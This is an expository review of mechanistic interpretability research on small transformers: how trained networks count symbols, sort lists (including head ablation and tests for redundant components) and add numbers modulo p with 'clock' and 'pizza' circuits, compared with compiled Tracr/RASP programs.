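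Let *h* be the hidden unit's value and *r* the value it should have for a given count. If the output layer gives that count the score 2*rh* − *r*², which is linear in *h*, the count whose *r* is nearest to *h* always gets the highest score. For the marker's weight, the values of *r* are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The output layer therefore holds one entry for each possible count, and this table replaces the lookup that a Tracr model does in its feed-forward layer. A trained network of this kind could use the same algorithm as the compiled histogram but turn the marker's weight into a count in a different way.

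The table works less well for large counts. The correct count's score exceeds the next-highest score by the squared distance between their reciprocals, which is about 0.028 between counts of 1 and 2 but only 0.00008 between 9 and 10. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trade-off for a single softmax head that counts one symbol and has no feed-forward layer. If the network outputs a number for rounding, its weight vectors must grow in proportion to *L*. If it chooses among counts, the weight vectors can stay bounded, but the network must store one for every count and the margins shrink with length.

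Shaffy and colleagues also note that Behrens and colleagues' analysis, like Tracr, omits layer normalisation. Normalisation after attention keeps only a vector's direction, so the count is encoded as an angle. For a numerical output, the required size of the weight vectors then grows as *L* to the power 3/2, or only as *L* to the power 3/4 if the normalisation includes a learned rescaling. Neither set of hand-built solutions is a reliable guide to what is easy for a normalised network.

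### What training found

For the main experiments, Behrens and colleagues set *T* to 32 and *L* to 10 and tried fourteen values from 1 to 128 for both *d* and *p*. They trained each of six kinds of network five times for every combination of *d* and *p*, for a total of 5,880 runs. Each run lasted 500 epochs, with 10,000 newly generated sequences per epoch.

The sequences were generated by first choosing how to divide the ten positions into groups and then giving each group its own symbol. This makes large counts much more common than they would be if each token were drawn at random from the 32 symbols. In that case, about 75% of the correct answers would be 1, and a network could score well without counting.

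The results largely matched the constructions. The three kinds of network with a relation-based solution reached high or perfect accuracy with fewer parameters than the others, while the three kinds with an inventory-based solution needed a larger feed-forward layer to reach perfect accuracy. Further experiments with 64 symbols and sequences of 15 tokens showed the same pattern.

Behrens and colleagues also examined the attention and feed-forward layers of trained networks to identify the method. Depending on the attention, the feed-forward layer either detected a single direction in the space of token vectors, as relation-based counting requires, or acted as a lookup table over the symbols, as in inventory-based counting. This is stronger evidence than the 2021 heatmaps because it covers both layers and agrees with a prediction about network size. But the result still lacks a causal test,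 because they mostly inspected components without intervening on them.

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, measured where in the network the count becomes available. They used the same *T* and *L* but larger networks, with 128 dimensions, four heads, learned position vectors and, in the standard version, 512 hidden units. At several points in the residual stream, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the count from the vector. Before attention, the probe was right about 18% of the time. After attention, it was right 75.5% of the time in networks with a standard feed-forward layer, but only 28.2% of the time in networks with a gated one, where one set of hidden values multiplies another.

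The probe separates the two strategies because an inventory stores each symbol's count in a different entry, so no single linear readout can find the count for every symbol. Consistent with the probe results, 93% of hidden units in the gated networks responded selectively to particular symbols by a strict criterion, compared with 33% in the standard networks. Smithline and Mascioli therefore classify the gated networks as inventory-style and the standard ones as relation-style.

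The second label does not fit the table of constructions, where softmax attention without a marker is paired with an inventory. Smithline and Mascioli describe no marker, but their extra heads and position vectors may explain the mismatch, since a second head can replace the marker. The standard networks also look like a mixture, because a third of their hidden units were selective and the feed-forward layer still added 24 percentage points to the probe's accuracy. Relation-based and inventory-based counting may be best understood as two ends of a range.

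When Smithline and Mascioli froze the attention at its random initial weights and trained the rest, standard networks still reached 98.3% accuracy. Freezing the feed-forward layer at its random weights instead gave 96.6%. But removing the feed-forward layer from a fully trained network cut accuracy to about 10%. A network can therefore learn most of the task in either component, even though a fully trained network depends on both. Finding one strategy in a trained network is not evidence that training could not have produced the other.

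### More symbols than dimensions

If *d* is smaller than *T*, the token vectors cannot all be orthogonal, which makes this a simple case of superposition. Among *T* vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions, at least one pair has a dot product with an absolute value of at least √((*T* − *d*)/(*d*(*T* − 1))). For 32 symbols in 16 dimensions, this bound is 0.18.

An overlap of that size can make an inventory's counts badly wrong. Consider a sequence with one B and nine copies of the symbol whose vector overlaps with B's by 0.18. A detector that measures the tally's component in B's direction gets 1 from the B and 9 × 0.18 from the other symbol, so it outputs about 2.6 instead of 1. Yehudai and colleagues, who analyse the same strategy under the name "Histogram", prove that if there are at least twice as many symbols as dimensions, then for any choice of token vectors some sequences produce an error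 that grows at least as fast as the square root of the length.

Relation-based counting has the same problem without softmax, because a non-matching token with an overlap of 0.18 gets 18% of the weight of a match. Softmax widens the gap between matches and non-matches. If the network multiplies the dot products by 10 before the softmax, each non-match gets *e* to the power of −8.2 times the weight of a match, or about 0.0003. The nine wrong tokens together then add about 0.002 of a match instead of 1.6. Softmax does not help fixed mixing in this way, because the scores in fixed mixing do not depend on the tokens.

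Behrens and colleagues found that trained networks could reach perfect accuracy with fewer dimensions (*d*) than symbols. How few they needed depended on the kind of attention and the number of hidden units. Using softmax with a marker made networks more robust when *d* was small, and some of these networks also worked with few hidden units.

In theory, a comparing network with a marker and softmax can solve the task with only four dimensions for any alphabet. Two dimensions place the symbols around a circle, one holds a constant that lets every token match the marker, and one is used only by the marker. Each symbol matches itself best, so sharp enough attention selects only the right tokens. But neighbours on a circle of 32 symbols overlap by 0.98, so the network would have to multiply its scores by more than 400 to suppress them as strongly as in the example above.

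Gradient descent does not always find the solutions that exist. Behrens and colleagues caution that training might not converge to the weights they constructed. Yehudai and colleagues prove that relation-based counting, which they call "CountAttend", works with one layer and one head if *d* exceeds the logarithm of the vocabulary size and the feed-forward layer grows with sequence length. Yet the transformers they trained on sequences of 50 to 200 tokens got steadily worse as the vocabulary grew, until they did no better than guessing the average count. Adding dimensions, layers and heads delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

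They attribute this to overlapping vectors, which require a network to have larger weights to tell similar tokens apart. They also call *d* = *T* a sharp threshold. This is accurate for the inventory construction, but the performance of their own networks declined gradually. Behrens and colleagues also found perfect scores below the threshold, which shows that it does not limit counting in general. Those scores come from sequences of only ten tokens, though, where interference has less room to accumulate.

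### An informal result on majority

A 2026 forum post compares a hand-built and a learned solution on an even simpler task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s. The work is informal and covers only very small networks, so it deserves less weight than the studies above. The hand-built solution attends uniformly, which gives the share of 1s, and checks whether that share exceeds one half. The learned solutions came from one-layer, single-head networks with one-dimensional token vectors, trained on strings of 11 symbols. With Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, all ten runs reached 100% accuracy on strings of 301 symbols, but instead of attending uniformly, 1s attended mostly to 1s and 0s to 0s in every run. Basic gradient descent did no better than chance, although the same architecture can implement the uniform solution. The hand-built solution here ignores what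 the tokens are while the learned one compares them, apparently the reverse of one-layer sorting.

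## Ablation evidence on how trained sorting networks divide the work

Most of the evidence so far comes from measuring outputs and inspecting attention. For sorting, researchers have also removed heads and layers from trained networks to see how the output changes. In the compiled sorter, which serves as the baseline, removing either the counting head or the moving head ruins the output for nearly every list, but the idle second feed-forward layer could be removed without loss. Trained sorters divide the work less neatly among their heads and layers.

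### A network that looks up the next number

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no feed-forward layer. The design comes from an interpretability puzzle, *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*. The input contains the unsorted list, a separator and the sorted list, as in "8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8". Starting at the separator, the network must predict the next number in the sorted list at each position. In the standard setup, each list has ten different numbers from 0 to 50. The residual stream has 96 dimensions and each head has 48. Urdshals and Urdshals trained the network on 150,000 lists with layer normalisation and weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero.

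The compiled sorter has to fill every position at once, whereas this network only has to find the smallest listed number above the current one, which a single head can do. Suppose the current number is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15. If attention scores are highest just above the current number and fall from there, 12 gets most of the weight and the head copies it. The network never computes a number's position in the sorted output. RASP cannot express this step as one selector, because the condition "greater than 10" selects both 12 and 15. Choosing the nearer one would take something like `select_best`, the extra operation that Weiss and colleagues sketched. The trained network therefore uses a different algorithm from the compiled sorter, but part of that difference comes from the task format.

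An earlier hackathon project, *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, found that one head is enough. Urdshals and Urdshals confirmed this in a first write-up of their work, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, where a one-head network reached 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps. A two-head network therefore has one more head than the task requires.

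To work out what each head does, Urdshals and Urdshals multiplied its matrices together with those that translate between tokens and vectors. This gives two tables per head, each with a row and a column for every token. The QK table contains the attention score for each pair of tokens. The OV table contains how much attending to each token changes the output score of every token. A positive diagonal in the OV table means that the head copies the token it attends to, and a negative diagonal means that it makes that token less likely. The tables leave out layer normalisation, so they only approximate what the head does when the network runs.

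### Three arrangements of two heads

In the standard setup, both heads at first copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later in training they divide the numbers between them, each copying only those in certain contiguous ranges. Urdshals and Urdshals call this *vocabulary splitting*. Which head copies the next number then depends on that number's value, whereas the compiled sorter uses the same head to move every token.

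When they trained the network on lists with smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers, the split did not last. One head's ranges shrank until they almost disappeared. Its OV diagonal then turned negative across the whole vocabulary, while the other head copied every number. They call this arrangement *copy suppression*, after a head in GPT-2. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes how that head attends to tokens the model is already predicting and makes most of them less likely.

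In the third arrangement, *one-head sorting*, one head does essentially all the sorting, and the entries in the other head's tables are orders of magnitude smaller.

Urdshals and Urdshals tested the copy-suppression network by *mean ablation*, replacing each head's output in turn with its average over the dataset. Without the suppressing head, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose slightly. The copying head accounted for nearly all of the performance. The suppressing head is unlikely to be a backup for the copying head, because it lowers the scores of the numbers that head copies.

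Removing the suppressing head also spread the output probabilities more evenly, so the head had been making the network more confident. This is surprising because the head counteracts copying, and one proposed role of copy suppression in GPT-2 is to reduce overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads calibrate the copying head by raising or lowering confidence, whichever helps, and a sorter that is always right benefits from more confidence. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose because its suppressing head comes after the copying heads and can respond to their output, while the sorter's two heads work in parallel.

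The evidence that the sorting network's heads split the vocabulary comes from the weight tables, not ablation. If the tables are right, removing one head should spoil predictions within its ranges and leave other predictions intact. A blog post, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, reports this result for a different task, counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. The trained network has two attention layers with four heads each, and the post's analysis assigns each second-layer head its own group of symbols. Mean ablation of one of these heads reduced accuracy to 0% on sequences that contained its symbols but left it at 100% on sequences without them. The predicted count fell by roughly the number of distinct symbols in the ablated head's group. Training can therefore split one operation by vocabulary, but the sorting network still needs to be tested separately.

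### How the training lists affect the arrangement

The arrangement depends on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. In one series of experiments, Urdshals and Urdshals kept the average gap at about 5 and widened the range of allowed gaps. These are the results on either side of each transition:

| Allowed gaps | Variance of the gaps | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|---|
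| 2 to 11 | 6.8 | one-head sorting |
| 2 to 12 | 7.6 | copy suppression |
| 2 to 19 | 10.5 | copy suppression |
| 2 to 21 | 10.8 | vocabulary splitting |

Their explanation is that one head can handle regular lists alone, so weight decay shrinks the other. With slightly more varied lists, the weaker head remains useful for small corrections, and with still more variation it takes over part of the vocabulary. But the mean and variance of the gaps cannot fully explain the division. Lists of 22 numbers with a mean gap of 2.3 and a variance of 2.6 led to vocabulary splitting, while ten-number lists with almost the same values, 2.4 and 2.7, led to copy suppression.

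The gaps also affect how finely the heads divide the vocabulary. A head can select 12 over 15 only if their attention scores differ enough, and that difference is roughly the slope of the scores times the gap of 3. Smaller gaps therefore require steeper slopes, which are easier for a head to achieve over a narrow range. Across datasets whose mean gaps differed by a factor of about ten, the slope times the mean gap stayed nearly constant, and the ranges widened as the gaps grew. Urdshals and Urdshals did not change the slopes directly, so this evidence is only correlational.

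Some transitions seem to go only one way. Further training on lists with smaller gaps switched a vocabulary-splitting network to copy suppression, but further training on the standard lists did not switch a copy-suppression network back. The researchers think this is because a head's ranges can shrink gradually, while there is no similarly smooth route from suppression back to splitting.

In networks with three or four heads, two heads still split the vocabulary between them. A third head suppressed copying, and in the four-head network the fourth eventually copied the full range. Adding heads therefore did not simply split the vocabulary more finely.

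Urdshals and Urdshals regard vocabulary splitting as simpler than the overlapping stage before it because the local learning coefficient fell as the heads separated. This coefficient estimates how far the weights can vary around a solution before the loss rises. However, it also fell somewhat in the one-head network, which cannot split the vocabulary between heads, and the earlier write-up acknowledges that the link to specialisation is not conclusive. They tried only three random seeds for the standard network and did not systematically check how much the other results depend on the seed.

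### Three meanings of redundancy

Researchers use the word "redundant" for at least three situations. A component is *unused capacity* if the network does not rely on it and could not use it as a replacement for anything else. An operation is *split* if several components each do part of it and the network needs them all. Components are *true duplicates* if each can do the whole job when the other is missing. For a network that sorts perfectly with two heads, A and B, ablation should give these results:

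| Situation | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is unused capacity | no loss | sorting fails | sorting fails |
| A and B split the operation | A's share fails | B's share fails | sorting fails |
| A and B are true duplicates | no loss | no loss | sorting fails |

Removing only A cannot distinguish an unused head from a duplicate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove a general version of this point. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact network. Their method removes the main component first and then tests each candidate:

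backup score = effect of removing the candidate after the main component is gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

A positive score means that the candidate became more important once the main component was missing.

The idea of backups comes from earlier work on language models, which found that when an important component was removed, others sometimes compensated. This is called *self-repair*. Gong and colleagues describe an example from GPT-2, which has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three main heads that copy the name lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

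Even the expected sign of the effect varies between papers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), another study of GPT-2, treats joint damage far above the sum of the separate damages as evidence of redundancy. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines a small transformer trained to classify particle jets, treats joint damage below that sum as the evidence. Duplicate components fit the GPT-2 study's criterion, because removing either one is harmless but removing both is harmful. Joint damage below the sum better fits an operation split between components, because if removing either one breaks the network, removing both can't do twice as much damage.

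*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of ablation studies, reports that pruning can remove most attention heads with an acceptable loss of performance. The removed heads may have been unused or may have duplicated other heads.

### Unused layers and shared heads

The clearest evidence of unused capacity in trained sorters comes from Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer, feed-forward layers and no position vectors. The training data used the same format of unsorted list, separator and sorted list, and most lists had 16 different numbers.

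With the second attention layer removed, some of the trained networks still sorted every list correctly, so they had not been using that layer. The others sorted almost none. Removing the first attention layer reduced accuracy to zero in every network.

The scale of the starting weights strongly influenced which solution the networks learned. With a vocabulary of 128 and random starting weights at a scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 networks needed the second attention layer. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased that share to 100%, while raising only the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to zero. Larger vocabularies also made networks more likely to use both layers, while wider residual streams made them less likely to.

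Networks that relied on both attention layers sorted lists far longer than those in training, but networks that used only one did not. Longer lists from the same vocabulary have smaller gaps between numbers, and the networks that used only one layer also failed on lists of consecutive numbers. Testing on random lists of the training length, where accuracy was 100%, therefore did not reveal this difference.

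Most of the networks that used both layers could still predict the next number perfectly without the second attention layer when that number was only 1 higher. For larger gaps, they needed the second layer. Gatmiry and colleagues also found that the first layer passes on a rough upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search. Neither layer corresponds to a step of the compiled sorter.

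Spare heads behaved differently from spare layers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer networks with two heads, where each head was large enough to sort by itself. Removing either head made every network lose most of its accuracy. This supports the view that the heads split the operation, and it rules out true duplicates in those networks, at least for sorting whole lists.

The ablation measured only the share of lists sorted entirely correctly, which is too coarse to show how the heads split the work. Suppose each head copied a different half of a 256-number vocabulary. Fewer than one in 30,000 random lists of 16 numbers would fall entirely within one half. Removing a head would therefore reduce whole-list accuracy to almost zero, even if half of the individual predictions were still right.

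The ablation method may also exaggerate how much the networks needed each head. Gatmiry and colleagues set a head's output to zero, which also removes its average output. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* points out that mean ablation keeps this average. A network could depend on the constant part of a head's output without needing any information from the head.

### The search for true duplicates

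Gatmiry and colleagues found that the two layers' roles partly overlap at a gap of 1. They redirected each layer's attention to a wrong number and checked whether the network then predicted that number. For the first layer, they changed only the pathway that bypasses the second attention layer. In about 20% of cases at this gap, each intervention changed the prediction on its own. By a gap of 20, the first layer's direct pathway had almost no influence, while redirecting the second layer's attention still changed the prediction nearly every time.

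This shows that both pathways can influence the same answer, but not that either could produce it alone. A test for duplicates would remove each pathway separately at a gap of 1 and then remove both. Networks with four or eight heads per layer could also be tested for duplicates, because removable heads were more common in them. Removing one head at a time cannot show whether those heads were unused or had backups.

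The closest evidence for duplicate components in a trained sorter comes from *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026), a single-author preprint. Ye trained ten sorting networks, each with four layers of four heads, and selected components that ranked much higher by gradient size than by the damage from removing them. Removing one of these components reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them from a network reduced it by 43.8 points.

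Removing these heads together did roughly four times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares removing the whole group with the average effect of removing one head. Ye's counts include 35 such heads across the ten networks, or three to four per network, so their individual effects would add up to about 11 points. The joint damage ranged from 10 points in one network to 73 in another, where accuracy fell to zero.

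That is still more damage than the sum of the individual effects, as duplicates would produce, but there are other explanations. Suppose the correct number leads by 3 points in the output scores and two heads contribute 2 points each. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays correct. Removing both makes it wrong, even though neither head compensated for the other. Measuring the scores as well as the accuracy would show this, because the lead would fall by 4 points, the sum of the two heads' separate effects. Ye also selected components whose individual effects were small relative to their gradients, which favours a large ratio.

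Ye trained the networks on lists of three to seven numbers but ablated them on lists of eight to eleven, where they got between 22% and 36% of lists wrong even before ablation. The heads might matter differently on lists of the training length.

There is therefore little evidence for true duplicates in small sorting networks, and much better evidence for unused layers and split operations. Applying Gong and colleagues' test to Ye's networks, using output scores and lists of the training length, would show whether any head becomes more important when another is removed.

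## Trained modular addition compared with a lookup table

On histograms and sorting, trained networks mostly use operations that RASP has or nearly has, such as comparing tokens and counting matches. Their method for modular addition looks very little like a compiled program. The task is to find (*a* + *b*) mod *p*, the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In the usual version of the task, the input has three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign.

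### What a compiler would produce

A RASP program for the task can fetch the two numbers and add them:

```
first  = aggregate(select(indices, 0, ==), tokens)
second = aggregate(select(indices, 1, ==), tokens)
answer = (first + second) % p
```

Two attention heads copy *a* and *b* to the last position, and a feed-forward layer looks up their sum modulo *p*. Tracr's lookup table for two one-hot inputs has one hidden unit for every pair of values, so the layer needs 113² = 12,769 hidden units when *p* is 113.

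Tracr does all of the addition during compilation, when it evaluates the last line for every pair and stores the results. The finished model stores the answers to 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 separately and makes no use of the fact that they are equal.

This adder's size is calculated from Tracr's rules, not measured. The table could be much smaller if the program stored the numbers as magnitudes, averaged *a* and *b* with a single head, and looked up the answer from the average. Only 225 sums are possible, from 0 to 224, so 225 entries should be enough. The 12,769 entries therefore result from one-hot inputs rather than from compilation itself, though the smaller model would still get its answer from a stored list.

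### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail how a trained transformer adds modulo 113. Their network has one layer with 128 dimensions, four attention heads and 512 hidden units, which is far too few units for the one-hot table. They trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but kept failing on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, after which its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. A table filled in from the training pairs would have no entries for the other 70%, so the final network must use some regularity of addition.

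The regularity is that adding modulo *p* works like turning a wheel. Suppose each number *x* has the angle 2π*kx*/*p*, where the whole number *k* is the frequency. With *k* = 1, the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 sit in order around a circle. With a higher *k*, each step from one number to the next covers *k* times that angle. Adding two numbers adds their angles, and a full turn changes nothing, so the remainder takes care of itself. The network does this for a few frequencies at once. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, the steps for each frequency are:

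1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, stores *a* as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* as cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these values into the angle of the sum, using the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). This equals cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*), and the values for *c* are fixed weights, so a matrix multiplication is enough.

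The network then adds up the scores from all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is the answer.

Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 6, where the answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1, each step covers 51.4°, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. Their cosines and sines are (−0.90, 0.43) and (0.62, −0.78). The identities give a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and a sine of (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. That is the point at 102.9°, where the number 2 sits. The candidates score as follows:

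| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The compiled model has one hidden unit for each of the 49 input pairs, and the unit for (3, 6) would switch on and write a 2. The trained network also has tables, since its embedding stores a row for every number, but they have *p* rows rather than *p*².

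### Why one frequency is too weak

With seven candidates and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. With 113 candidates, the runner-up scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998. Changing the frequency *k* doesn't widen this gap, because 113 is prime and a different *k* only changes which wrong answers come second. At frequency 14, the answers off by 8 come second, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn.

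The right answer still has the highest score, but after softmax a lead of 0.0015 makes it barely more probable than the runner-up. To give the right answer as high a probability as the trained network eventually did, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by roughly 10,000.

Other frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but, as Nanda and colleagues point out, −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those two frequencies, but about −0.65 at frequency 52 (the paper prints −0.56). Their network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, and multiplying the scores by about 7 would give the same confidence.

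### Evidence from weights and ablations

A Fourier transform expresses a list of numbers as a mixture of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the network's embedding, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were more than negligible, and the later layers used 5 of them. The matrix that maps the hidden units to the output scores consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at those 5 frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

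This matrix projects the hidden units onto ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. If the account is right, each projection should be proportional to the cosine or sine of the summed angle, *w*(*a*+*b*). For the cosine at frequency 14, the best fit was 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), close to the equal coefficients that the trigonometric identity requires. Across the ten directions, a pure cosine or sine of *w*(*a*+*b*) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the about 1.4 million output scores.

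Close fits could still describe activity the network does not rely on. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, which is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
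| Keep only the waves in *a* + *b* in those units | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden units | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Three of these changes improved the network by removing something slightly harmful, some of which may have been left over from when the network had only memorised its training pairs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no damage. Lindner and colleagues cite these replacements as strong evidence for the explanation and suggest that researchers could insert compiled components into trained networks in the same way.

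Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. Removing those frequencies raised the loss above 6, which is worse than guessing, and removing all the others lowered it. All five networks therefore used the same algorithm.

### Attention that multiplies

In the compiled adder, attention moves the numbers and the feed-forward layer does the computing. The trained network mixes these jobs. Each of its heads divides its attention between *a* and *b* in proportions that vary smoothly with both numbers, which no RASP selector can express. The weight on *a* is close to one half plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. This formula explains about 98% to 99% of the variance in every head.

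Two of the four heads use these varying weights to multiply, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. Each head's attention weights follow a wave of its frequency, and it copies cosines and sines of the same frequency. Its output is the attention weight times the copied value, so it contains the products in the second step of the algorithm. The other two heads have opposite patterns, so their variations cancel, and together they only amplify the waves at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this compensates for weight decay, which keeps the embedding small.

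The feed-forward layer therefore has to compute the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, though its hidden units only add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero. Even so, the 433 units that Nanda and colleagues replaced each behave much like a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

### Clock and pizza circuits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, presents the trigonometric identities as the algorithm that analyses of grokked networks recover. But training can also lead to a different algorithm, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* with networks that add modulo 59. They call the first algorithm, which relies on multiplication, the *clock*. In some networks, they fixed the attention so that *a* and *b* always got the same weight, which removed the clock's means of multiplying.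 Those networks still learned to add, using what they call the *pizza* algorithm.

The embedding still places the numbers on a circle, but fixed attention gives only the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.14, −0.17), at an angle of 231.4° around the centre. Doubling this angle and subtracting a full turn gives 102.9°, the position of 2. This works for every pair because the midpoint's angle is either half the sum of the two numbers' angles or half a turn away from it, and doubling turns that half turn into a full turn.

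The numbers 4 and 5 have the same sum as 3 and 6, and their midpoint lies in the same direction from the centre but further out. The midpoints of all pairs whose sum leaves remainder 2 lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore has to identify which line a midpoint is on or, with some tolerance, which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it.

A feed-forward layer can approximate cos 2*t* from cos *t* and sin *t* without multiplying them. Two hidden ReLU units, one for *x* and one for −*x*, add up to |*x*|, and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* for any angle *t*. Zhong and colleagues analyzed the weights of one attention-free pizza network and found 44 hidden units that processed a single circle. Their combined output was very nearly a pure wave in the doubled angle.

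The pizza algorithm scores a candidate *c* as |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). This is the clock's score times a factor that depends on the distance between *a* and *b*. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, the factor is 0.22 at frequency 1, so the right answer scores 0.22 and its neighbours 0.14. The factor is zero for numbers directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

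Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the two algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how an output score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A pizza uses only their sum, so the responses are identical. In a clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the responses generally differ. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of correct-answer scores among pairs the same distance apart, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is close to 0 if distance largely determines the score. For *circle isolation*, the researchers kept only one circle of the embedding and checked which sums the network still got right.

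| Test | Clock | Pizza | Network with learned attention | Network with fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | low | close to 100% | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with one circle | same at all distances | fails at some distances | same at all distances | falls to zero at some distances |

With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. When the first two tests give conflicting results, Zhong and colleagues take low distance irrelevance as the sign of a pizza and use symmetric gradients only to rule out a clock.

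The distance factor also helps identify the algorithm used by the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. If the network used only the pizza algorithm at one of its frequencies *w*, a cosine of *w*(*a*+*b*) would explain only about 81% of the variance in the corresponding direction, because it omits the distance factor. All ten measured values are above 93%, even at the three frequencies whose products do not come from attention. None of the frequencies appears to use the pizza algorithm alone, although the fits alone do not show how the feed-forward layer forms the products at those three frequencies.

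### Several circuits in one network

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended learned and fixed attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly learned attention learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the clock algorithm. They think this is because extra width strengthens the feed-forward layer more than it strengthens attention. After several attempts, they also found the pizza algorithm in a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention, so the algorithm can arise without artificially fixed attention.

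A single network can run several pizzas in parallel. Each circle has a different frequency, so different pairs of inputs are nearly opposite on each one, and one circle can handle sums that another gets wrong. In the fixed-attention network, one circle alone reached 32.8% accuracy, while the three main circles together reached 99.7%.

The same network also had three companion circles, in which the step between neighbouring numbers is half as large. Numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together on its companion. Early in another training run, removing a similar circle cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. By the end of training, the companions contributed little and reached 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form to compensate for pairs that the main circles handle poorly, and that weight decay later removes them.

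It is less certain whether a clock and a pizza also coexist in one network. Because the test scores change continuously near the boundary, Zhong and colleagues suggest that some circles there may act as clocks and others as pizzas. Isolating each circle in such a network and measuring its distance irrelevance would settle the question.

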